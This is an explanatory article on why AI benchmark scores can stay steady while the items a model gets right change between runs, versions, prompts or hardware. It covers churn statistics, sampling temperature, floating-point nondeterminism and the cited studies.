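# Item-level changes behind stable benchmark scores

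## What a benchmark score counts and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to measure an AI model's ability in an area such as mathematics, legal reasoning or programming. Most people see only one number from the results, the percentage of the set that the model got right. Developers quote this score when they release a model, buyers compare scores, and policymakers treat them as evidence of what a system can do. But a score can stay the same even when the model gets different questions right. If a model starts to answer 50 questions it used to miss, and starts to miss 50 it used to answer, its score doesn't change. Only a question-by-question comparison of the two sets of results shows the difference.

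### From a question to a score

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. Testing software puts each item into a prompt, the full text the model receives, which includes instructions, the question and often a required answer format. The model writes a response, and a scoring rule converts it into a mark. On a four-option question, the rule may find the word "Answer" and compare the letter after it with the key, ignoring any reasoning the model wrote beforehand. In the simplest case, a match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Accuracy is the average of these marks, so 700 ones over 1,000 items make 70%. Some benchmarks award partial credit or use a second language model as the grader.

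Several settings can change a model's response to the same question. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every candidate. The temperature setting controls how the software chooses among them. At zero it always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it draws at random, giving less probable tokens more of a chance. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, so the same seed should produce the same draws. The model version also matters, because a product name can refer to different models at different times, while a dated identifier specifies one version. The condition of a test consists of the model version, prompt, seed, serving software and scoring rule.

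*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is official guidance from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because a provider's servers process requests in batches. It also tells testers to record the model version and prompt templates and to keep full logs, since mean accuracy is not enough on its own.

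Researchers often don't follow that advice. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run already produces a mark for every item, but researchers routinely discard the marks once they have the total. Keeping them seems feasible, since the paper's own archive, OpenEval, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

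### Four kinds of item

If a tester runs the same items before and after some change, each item falls into one of four cells.

| | Correct after | Incorrect after |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before** | both correct (*r*) | lost (*l*) |
| **Incorrect before** | gained (*g*) | both wrong (*w*) |

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use this same table. They credit the underlying problem to the statistician Quinn McNemar, who in 1947 considered how to compare two percentages from the same sample.

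Let the letters stand for shares of all items, so that *r* + *l* + *g* + *w* = 1. The accuracy before the change is *a* = *r* + *l*, and the accuracy afterwards is *b* = *r* + *g*. Subtracting one from the other removes *r* and leaves

*b* − *a* = *g* − *l*.

An item that goes from correct to incorrect between two conditions is a loss, and one that goes from incorrect to correct is a gain. If *l* and *g* are the shares of items that are losses and gains, the net change in score is *g* − *l*. Readers can calculate only this net change from a pair of published scores. Churn is *l* + *g*, the share of items whose correctness differs between the two conditions.

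Here are three ways in which a model can score 70% on 1,000 items both before and after a change.

| | No item changes | 50 lost, 50 gained | Largest possible exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 700 | 650 | 400 |
| Lost | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| Gained | 0 | 50 | 300 |
| Both wrong | 300 | 250 | 0 |
| Accuracy before and after | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Net change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Churn | 0% | 10% | 60% |

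In the middle column, the model now gets one in fourteen of the items it used to answer correctly wrong, but its score changes by less than a tenth of a point.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had one language model rewrite the prompts for another and tracked how the answer to each item changed. One of their tests consisted of 49 yes-or-no questions on the American law of hearsay. GPT-4o-mini answered 35 correctly with the original prompt and 34 with the revised one. It lost nine items and gained eight, while 26 stayed correct and six stayed wrong, so churn was 35%. The set is small, the experiment used a single seed, and Mitra and Mahmud caution that some of the changes may be ordinary variability in the model's output rather than an effect of the prompt. Whatever the cause, 17 items changed while the score moved by only one.

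### How much churn two scores allow

The two accuracies put some limits on churn. Adding them gives *a* + *b* = 2*r* + *l* + *g*, so churn equals *a* + *b* − 2*r*. For given accuracies, churn therefore depends only on *r*, the share of items that are correct both times.

That share can be no larger than the smaller of the two accuracies. At this maximum, churn is |*a* − *b*|, and every change runs in one direction. Nor can *r* fall below zero, and where the two accuracies add up to more than 1 the correct answers have to overlap by at least *a* + *b* − 1. Putting these minimum values into the formula gives the upper limit:

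|*a* − *b*| ≤ churn ≤ the smaller of *a* + *b* and 2 − *a* − *b*.

When two scores are both 70%, anywhere from 0 to 60% of the items can have changed, as the outer columns of the table above show. The range is widest at 50%, where anything from none to all of the items can have changed. It narrows towards the ends of the scale, and with two scores of 95% at most 10% can have changed. In *Launch and Iterate*, a 2016 conference paper, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues worked out that churn between scores of 90% and 91% can be anywhere from 1% to 19%.

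A very high score therefore helps limit how many items can change between right and wrong, because few errors remain to be exchanged. Scores in the middle of the scale give almost no information about the number of changes. If two models each had 70% accuracy and their successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 42% of items. Chance-corrected measures of agreement use this kind of baseline, but a real pair of conditions may be far from that figure, so the tester has to count the items that changed.

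### When one wrong answer replaces another

Churn, as defined here, counts changes in correctness. An answer change is any different answer to the same item, so it can occur without churn. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) describes an item whose true answer is C, where the old model picks A and the new one picks B. The item falls in the "both wrong" cell and adds nothing to churn. Where an item has several acceptable answers, a model can also swap one correct answer for another.

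In the first column of the worked example, different wrong answers could have replaced all 300 wrong answers. Churn would be zero even though 30% of the answers had changed. This cannot happen on yes-or-no items, because each has only one wrong answer.

How much the distinction matters depends on the test. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, a study of compressed language models, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) left wrong-to-wrong changes out of their count of flips. They estimated that including them on multiple-choice tests would raise the count by roughly 20 to 40%. They left them out partly because two wrong responses in free-form text almost never match word for word, so a count of changed answers would mostly register differences in phrasing. They also thought that users may care less about such changes. Echterhoff and colleagues disagree, arguing that a person who has learned how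 a model goes wrong, and how to work around it, has to start again when the mistakes change. Both can be right for different users, and it seems sensible to report flips and wrong-to-wrong changes separately wherever the answers are short enough to compare.

The older literature uses the word "churn" in both senses. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) uses it for any disagreement between two image classifiers, including changes from one wrong answer to another. The paper shows that this disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates, which is again 2 − *a* − *b*. In its experiments, repeated training runs of the same network on a standard set of small images each reached about 91.7% accuracy, and pairs of runs disagreed on about 8% of the images, nearly half of what the bound allows.

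### When the exchange matters

Item-level changes matter most to someone who relied on an item that the model now gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose software predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital after discharge. Over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor may now make wrong decisions about patients she used to handle well.

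Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which paid online workers sorted objects into defective and sound ones, with advice from an assistant that was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, and earned nothing for doing the work by hand. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%. When the update introduced errors on objects where workers had learned to trust the assistant, the teams did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate one, because the workers had to relearn where it made mistakes. The penalty was set high to imitate high-stakes work, and the harm would presumably shrink with a smaller penalty. Still, the result shows fairly clearly that a higher score can come with a worse outcome. In the middle column of the worked example, their compatibility score, the share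 of previously correct items that stay correct, would be 650 out of 700, or 93%.

Some items also matter more than others, regardless of the user. Plain accuracy gives a question about a drug's maximum safe dose the same weight as one about the name of the chemist who discovered it, so a model that starts getting the name right and the dose wrong keeps the same score. NAAIMES mentions worst-case statistics as an alternative to the mean for risk assessment.

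For some uses, the exchange may be harmless. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A tester who wants to measure generalized accuracy treats the items as a sample. If a model gets one long division problem wrong and another right, reversing last week's results, its estimated skill at long division stays the same, and nobody was depending on the answers to those particular problems. Dutta and colleagues similarly concede that accuracy alone might suffice if the benchmark closely matches the intended use.

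The argument holds only if the questions the model newly gets wrong are similar to those it newly gets right. If it gets fifty more chemistry questions wrong and fifty more history questions right, its total score stays the same, but it has become worse at chemistry. Item-level results are needed to tell whether the losses cluster.

Low churn is useful even to a tester who cares only about the average, because it reduces the labelling needed to show that one model is better. In Cormier and colleagues' example of two models that score 90% and 91%, if churn is 1%, the better model is right every time the two differ, and ten labelled differences are enough to establish the improvement. If churn is 19%, the better model is right in only ten of every nineteen differences, and the tester has to label almost 1,000 of them.

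### Where the idea comes from

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trace the measure to 2004 work by Madani and others, who called it disagreement and used it to estimate how well a classifier would do on new data. The name "churn" was introduced in a 2016 paper on production software by Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, most of them at Google. Each time a team improves and relaunches a classifier, some predictions change for no benefit, which disorients users and disturbs other programs that depend on the output. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) applied "prediction churn" to the more awkward case in which engineers retrain a network after a minor change, or none, and still get different predictions.

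The second strand comes from image recognition. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) start with a photo collection whose updated software mislabels pictures that the old version labeled correctly. Each new mistake feels like a step backward, even if there are fewer mistakes overall. They call these losses "negative flips" and the gains "positive flips", and the negative flip rate is the *l* of the table above. In one example, two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting points, both reached 78.3% accuracy but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If losses and gains were equal, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2% of the results from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. Echterhoff and colleagues later applied the negative flip rate to updates of language models. Mitra and Mahmud count the same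 transitions when only the prompt changes, calling them "regressions" and "recoveries".

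## Why the total stays steady while single items change

In the hearsay test, GPT-4o-mini lost nine items and gained eight, although nothing in the experiment forced the two numbers to be so close. Such near-ties are common, and chance is enough to explain most of them. On many items, a model is right in some runs and wrong in others. Over hundreds of these items, the lucky and unlucky results largely cancel in the total, but an item-by-item comparison still counts every change.

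### A success probability for each item

The success probability of item *i*, written *pᵢ*, is the chance that a model gets the item right when it runs again under the same condition. It is 1 for an item the model always solves and 0 for one it never solves. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) describes the model's result on each item in a run as one toss of a coin weighted by that item's *pᵢ*. Testers can't observe *pᵢ* directly, but they can estimate it by running the item many times and taking the share of correct answers.

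Suppose a model takes the same test twice, independently. An item changes if the model gets it right and then wrong, which has probability *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), or wrong and then right, which has the same probability. Adding the two and averaging over all *N* items gives

expected churn = Σ 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / *N*.

An item changes most often when *pᵢ* is 0.5, in half of all pairs of runs. At 0.9 it changes in 18% of pairs, and at 0 or 1 it never changes.

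The score needs one more assumption, that within a run, success on one item says nothing about success on another. The mark on item *i* has variance *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), and the variances of independent items add up. The score is the total divided by *N*, so its standard deviation, the typical distance between one run's score and the average over many runs, is

√(Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)) / *N*.

Both formulas contain the same sum, but only the second takes its square root. Making the test four times as long with similar items makes the sum four times as large. Churn is twice that sum divided by *N*, so it stays the same. The square root of the sum only doubles, so dividing it by an *N* four times as large halves the standard deviation.

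The standard deviation of the difference between two scores is √2 times that of a single score, which simplifies to √(churn / *N*). Kübler and colleagues derive the same expression for any two equally accurate conditions. When they ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model twice on 25,282 items, 1.31% changed between right and wrong. The formula gives a typical score difference of 0.07 points, and the actual difference was 0.02.

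### A worked example

Suppose a model always solves 500 items on a 1,000-item test, never solves 300, and solves each of the remaining 200 half the time. Its average score is 60%. Only those 200 items can change between two runs, each with probability 0.5, so the expected number of changes is 100, or 10% churn. Each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss, so gains and losses vary like heads and tails in 100 tosses of a fair coin. They usually differ by about 10, which moves the score by 1 point.

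With the same mix of items, the length of the test changes the score difference but not the churn:

| Items in the test | Items expected to change | Expected churn | Typical difference between two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1.0 point |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.3 points |

If an update raises the success probability of each of the 200 middle items from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected score rises by 200 × 0.1 = 20 items, or 2 points.

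| | Same model run twice | Old model, then updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | 50 | 40 |
| Expected gains | 50 | 60 |
| Expected churn | 10% | 10% |
| Expected net change | 0 | +2 points |

Churn is no higher than before, but the update has shifted the balance between gains and losses. Adding more items doesn't cancel a consistent shift in one direction. On 1,000 items, 2 points is about twice the typical chance difference, so a tester could miss the shift in a single pair of runs. On 10,000 items, it is about six times the typical chance difference and would be hard to overlook.

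The insensitivity of churn here is not a quirk of the numbers. If an item's success probability moves from *pᵢ* to *qᵢ*, the chance that it changes between the two conditions is

*pᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*) + *qᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) = *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*) + (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)².

The first two terms on the right add up to the average of the item's rerun noise (the churn when nothing was deliberately changed) under the old and new conditions. The last term is the excess churn. It is the square of the shift, so the direction doesn't matter and small shifts add very little. A shift of 0.1 adds only 0.01. In the example, the excess comes to two items out of 1,000, and the slightly lower noise of items at 0.6 offsets it.

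Real shifts can also cancel out. If the update had raised 100 of the middle items to 0.6 and lowered the other 100 to 0.4, the expected score would have stayed at 60%. Statistics doesn't guarantee this balance, and a longer test wouldn't make the gains and losses more equal. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, looked for such opposing shifts between small and large versions of BERT, an early Google language model. They trained 50 copies of each size to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then used the results to estimate each item's success probability. The largest version was 10 points more accurate than the smallest, yet it had a lower success probability on at least 4% of the items. Some of those items had doubtful or wrong labels in the answer key, but others were sound.

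### Where the unstable items are

In the worked example, all the changes occur in a fifth of the items. Real tests don't divide as cleanly, but they also contain a large block of stable items. Kübler and colleagues ran a Llama model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 difficult multiple-choice questions across academic subjects. On 5,604 items, or 47%, the model was right all ten times or wrong all ten times. When they later tested two compressed versions of the model, most of the items that changed had already varied in the ten runs.

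Ten runs cannot prove that an item is fixed. A model with a 0.95 probability of answering an item correctly has a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so the items that stayed the same across all ten runs must include some that would change in a longer series.

The share of items whose results change between runs depends on the test and the model. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 responses per item from four models at temperature 0.7. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most items had a success probability near 0 or 1. On MMLU-Pro, the probabilities spread across the whole range, possibly because harder questions need longer reasoning, which can vary more between responses. The largest model was the most stable on every test.

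The margin between a model's top two answers helps explain which multiple-choice items change. In a study of compressed models, Dutta and colleagues found that items tend to flip when the model gives its top two answers similar probabilities. If a model assigns 41% to option A and 39% to option B, it picks A at temperature zero, but a rounding error or a slightly different prompt can put B ahead. If it assigns 90% to A and 4% to B, the same disturbance doesn't change the answer. The flip affects correctness only if A or B is the right answer. Longer responses have no single margin, because a near-tie between two words early in the reasoning can change everything after it. Kübler and colleagues therefore ran items repeatedly to find the unstable ones.

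### When items move together

Unlike the churn formula, the formula for the score assumes that items are independent of each other. If something pushes many items the same way in one run, their errors no longer cancel, and scores vary more across runs than the formula predicts.

The results of Zhang and colleagues contain both cases. If the items are independent, their published standard errors imply that the best and worst of 50 single runs on MMLU-Pro should be about 1.2 points apart for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.5 for Ministral 8B. The reported gaps are 1.3 and 1.5. The same figures imply that two runs would differ on roughly 19% and 26% of the items, so many items change while the score stays steady, as the formulas predict. Llama 3.1 8B should have had a gap of about 1 point, but the reported gap is 10.0. Zhang and colleagues give no cause. A batch of cut-off or unreadable answers in one run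 would produce such a gap, and would be easy to spot in item-level results.

### Retraining with a new seed

The same mathematics applies when the randomness comes from training. A training seed determines things such as the network's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. Here *pᵢ* is the share of newly trained networks that get item *i* right. Zhong and colleagues found that two copies of a mid-sized BERT that differed only in the seed of their final training stage gave different predictions on about 8% of items, while their accuracies differed by 0.1 points. On most items, every copy was right or every copy was wrong.

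Jordan (2023), in *Calibrated Chaos*, tested the model of independent coins on about 350,000 networks, most of which sorted small photographs into ten classes. Fully trained networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test images. Networks with the same seed disagreed on 5.14% after Jordan multiplied a single starting weight in one of them by 1.001, so training evidently amplifies almost any difference. Across 60,000 runs, the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, and a simulation with 10,000 weighted coins, one per image, closely reproduced their spread. In a pair of images Jordan checked, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.84% did.

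Jordan calls this variance harmless. To see whether lucky seeds make better networks, he split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that scored best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. He estimates that the standard deviation between networks would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of new images. Someone who wants good average accuracy can therefore take any of the networks, but whether a network classifies the first image of that pair correctly depends on the seed.

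The argument holds only if the networks have finished training and the test images resemble the training images. After only four passes through the data, the scores spread more than twice as widely as independent coin flips would. Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on photographs from ImageNet, a larger collection, and estimated a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on similar photographs but 0.257 on sketches. He offers this result as a caveat to his paper's title.

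### Why disagreement can equal the error rate

The error rates of two models allow a wide range of possible disagreement between them. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that image classifiers trained with different seeds usually fall near the middle of that range, disagreeing about as often as a single network makes errors. In one set of 100 networks with different starting weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. The networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues also fit this pattern.

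Jiang and colleagues prove that the two are equal on average if the ensemble, meaning all the networks a training procedure can produce, is calibrated. In a calibrated ensemble, the share of networks that give an answer matches how often that answer is correct. For example, among all the items on which 70% of networks answer "yes", "yes" is correct for 70%.

On yes-or-no items where a share *q* of networks answer "yes", two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). By calibration, "yes" is correct for a share *q* of these items, where a network errs with probability 1 − *q*. "No" is correct for the rest, where it errs with probability *q*. The total error rate is therefore *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*). The correct answer behaves like one more network's answer, so a network disagrees with it as often as with another network.

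On yes-or-no items this disagreement is the same as churn, and with more options churn is somewhat lower.

The equality is between totals across all items and need not hold for any one item. An item adds 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) to churn and 1 − *pᵢ* to the error rate. It therefore adds more to churn than to error if the model usually gets it right, and less if the model usually gets it wrong. The model in the worked example has 40% error but only 10% churn because the 300 items it never solves count fully as errors and never change. If those were yes-or-no questions, the model would be giving the same wrong answer every time, which is extreme overconfidence.

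Jordan uses this to argue that some churn is unavoidable. If a training procedure gave identical predictions with every seed, its runs would all agree even where they were wrong, so it could be calibrated only if it made no errors.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the result has little practical use. It appealed to testers because they could estimate the error rate without knowing the correct answers, but checking calibration on new data requires those answers. They also found that calibration gets worse as networks disagree more, which is when a tester would most want the estimate. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the circularity. The mathematics is still correct, but nobody should assume the equality holds for a new kind of model without testing it.

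### Whether this carries over to language models

The equality often fails for language models. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) further trained RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on each of several tasks with five random seeds. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the error rate was 15.0%, but pairs of models disagreed on only 5.2% of items. On COPA, a small test about cause and effect, the error rate was 26.8% and disagreement was 32.4%. Disagreement on BoolQ was probably low because all five models started from the same pretrained weights and presumably inherited many of the same mistakes.

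Most benchmark reruns sample twice from one finished model, without retraining it. Jiang and colleagues note that their theorem also covers this case if the model's own answer probabilities are calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a weaker version of that condition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was correct. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered briefly. Models further trained to follow instructions were often overconfident.

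Step-by-step reasoning made base models miscalibrated in the other direction on school mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many single responses were wrong. Churn can then exceed the error rate. If every item had a success probability of 0.8, the error rate would be 20% and churn would be 32%.

Most models people use are instruction-trained. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after such training and found that average accuracy rose by 3.7% while calibration error rose by 13.1%. A tester therefore cannot infer a chat model's churn from its error rate, or vice versa, because an overconfident model may repeat its mistakes consistently enough to look reliable.

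Jordan's claim of harmlessness applies only partly to language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch with ten seeds at each of five sizes. As with the image classifiers, accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, two of the largest models were outliers in accuracy after sudden disruptions during training, so some seeds did produce a different model. Jordan found a similar problem when he trained BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. The estimated standard deviation of real accuracy was 0.21 points for the base version and 2.08 for the large one.

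These models are tiny by current standards, and repeating the experiment at the size of a leading model would be extremely expensive. Jordan's result may also not apply to a benchmark of specialist questions, because it depends on test items that resemble the training data. Such a benchmark is not a random sample of the text a language model learned from, so it may be closer to his sketches than to his photographs.

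## Running the same test twice

If a model passes an item on some runs of an unchanged test and fails it on others, something must differ between the runs. Often it is the random choice of tokens, which a tester can switch off by setting the temperature to zero. Results still vary at temperature zero because processors add rounded numbers in an order that can change from run to run, and a tiny numerical difference can change the course of a long answer. The scorer may also mark identical answers differently.

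### Drawing tokens at random

At every step, a model assigns a raw score *yᵢ* to each token *i* that could come next. The serving software, the program that runs the model and handles requests, turns these scores into probabilities. At temperature *T*, token *i* has probability

exp(*yᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*yⱼ* / *T*),

where the sum covers every candidate. Suppose two candidates have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the first rises to 69%, and at 0.1 to 98%. At exactly zero, where the formula has no value, the software just takes the top token.

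A single random draw can determine a model's answer to a multiple-choice item. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran a general-knowledge test ten times at each of three temperatures, telling models to give the letter of their answer first. They counted an item as consistent if the model gave the same letter in at least nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across runs | Consistent items |
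|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 0.2 points | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 61.6% | 0.3 points | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 points | 94% |

At a temperature of 1, the smaller model was inconsistent on half the items, yet its score typically differed from the average by only 0.3 points. The three larger models in the study were consistent on more than 85% of items at every temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is mostly a problem of small models. This conclusion may hold only for one-letter answers, because a long response involves many more random draws.

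Fixing the seed reduces differences between runs but doesn't eliminate them, because a rounding error can move the boundary between two tokens past the random number drawn, so the software picks a different token.

### Rounding at temperature zero

Computers store most numbers with limited precision. In a format with three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has the same result. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. Language models commonly run in the BF16 format, which keeps between two and three decimal digits, and every token depends on a very large number of additions.

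Explanations differ for why the order changes. A common one is that the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the scheduling of these parallel computations. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, disputes this. A GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get results identical to the last bit, but the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies. When there are few requests, the software may split each sum across several cores to keep them busy, whereas with many requests each core can do whole sums. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

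The essay backs this up with an experiment. Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. The company then replaced the model's arithmetic routines with versions whose order of operations doesn't depend on the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

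Some serving programs now offer a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of one such program, SGLang, in which 50 trials produced up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic inference is slower, and in Thinking Machines' trial, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

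Deterministic serving, like a fixed seed, makes a run repeatable by fixing one of its possible results, but it doesn't make the answers more robust. A different GPU or a new software version can change the order in which numbers are added, so an item where two answers are nearly tied may always be right on one machine and always wrong on another.

### How one token changes an answer

Rounding can change which of two similarly likely tokens ranks first, even when their probabilities are several percentage points apart. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "know" fell by three percentage points and "have" led by 0.01 points.

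In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how token probabilities shifted when they ran the same ten questions alongside changing sets of other requests. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 moved much less. The shifts were similar in all four models and on both NVIDIA and Huawei processors. If this holds beyond ten questions, some models give more consistent answers than others because they choose less often between tokens of similar probability or write shorter answers, not because their arithmetic is more exact.

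Longer responses are more likely to diverge between runs. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so once one token differs, the two responses continue from different texts. If each token had a one-in-1,000 chance of differing, a ten-token answer would have a 1% chance of diverging, and a 1,000-token answer would have a 63% chance.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on twelve setups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of its responses diverged somewhere among the twelve setups. Most of this divergence evidently did not change whether the answer was correct. The model's score had a standard deviation of 1.04 points across the setups. If the items are independent, this implies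 that about 11% of its answers switched between correct and incorrect from one setup to another.

On AIME'24, a competition paper with only 30 problems, the same model's score had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across repeated runs. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and the percentage of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin would vary by about as much. A score from a single run on such a short test therefore depends a good deal on luck.

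When Yuan and colleagues switched to FP32, a format with about seven decimal digits of precision, only 2.2% of the MATH500 responses diverged and the AIME score was the same in every setup. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so it is impractical for many services.

### The same model on other machines

Kübler and colleagues ran the cleanest control. Besides rerunning their Llama model unchanged on 25,282 items, they served it with different software, moved it from eight GPUs to one, and moved it to an older type of GPU. In theory, none of this should affect the answers.

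| Change from the first run | Churn | Items that changed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.31% | about 330 | +0.02 points |
| Different serving software | 2.76% | about 700 | +0.08 points |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | about 610 | +0.01 points |
| Older type of GPU | 2.73% | about 690 | +0.14 points |

On the older GPUs, the model missed about 330 items that it got right on the newer ones, and got right about 360 that it had missed. When this many answers change, chance alone typically moves the score by 0.10 points, so the net gain of 0.14 points is not unusual. Scores on individual tests changed more. On one of the six, a set of reasoning puzzles, the model scored 0.53 points higher on the older GPUs.

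Only the first row is strictly rerun noise, and it may understate what a customer of a busy commercial service would see. Repeating a command on a private machine probably groups the requests into similar batches each time, whereas a public server mixes them with other people's. The figures are also for a small model that doesn't reason at length, and longer answers diverge more often. Still, someone who upgrades the hardware and the model together should expect at least 2 or 3% of items to change for reasons unrelated to the new model.

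### When the total moves too

Scores are not always this steady. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. The models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are long out of date, but the results show how much a total score can change between runs.

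Their main measure, TARa@N (total agreement rate for answers over *N* runs), is the share of items on which the model gives the same answer in all *N* runs, whether or not that answer is correct. A stricter version, TARr@N, requires the whole text to match. On a task about following directions, GPT-4o had a TARa@10 of 99.6% and a TARr@10 of 46%, so its wording often changed but its answer almost never did. On 100 college mathematics questions, its TARa@10 was 50%, and no question had the same wording in all ten responses.

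On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 points between the best and worst of ten runs, partly because the tests had only 100 to 282 items. GPT-4o got 44 of the mathematics questions right in some runs and wrong in others. If it had an independent 50% chance of getting each of these right, its best and worst of ten runs would typically be about 10 points apart.

Size may be only part of the explanation. When Atil and colleagues ran two of the models 20 times on the mathematics questions, the scores did not follow the bell-shaped curve that independent items tend to produce. Results on some items may have changed together, although 20 runs are few for judging the shape of a curve. The models ran on commercial services that the researchers couldn't inspect, so the cause is unknown. When they ran the smallest model on their own GPUs, without the usual speed optimizations, the results were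 identical every time.

### Solved at least once, solved every time

Repeated runs give a tester two more scores besides the average. One is the share of items that the model solves at least once in *k* runs, and the other is the share that it solves every time. If the runs are independent, their expected values are the averages over all items of

1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ᵏ and *pᵢ*ᵏ.

Researchers often write the chance of solving an item at least once in k runs as pass@k, and the chance of solving it every time as pass^k. For two runs, the gap between them is 1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)² − *pᵢ*² = 2*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), which is the expected churn. The gap widens with more runs. If a model has a 50% chance of solving an item on each run, it has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs and a 0.1% chance of solving it every time.

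The few-shot results of Atil and colleagues, in which the prompt included some solved examples, show how far these scores can lie from that of a single run:

| Model and task | Solved every time in ten runs | Median single run | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, logical deduction | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 44% | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B, college mathematics | 22% | 54.5% | 85% |
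| Mixtral 8x7B, college mathematics | 3% | 31.5% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 34% | 38% | 39% |

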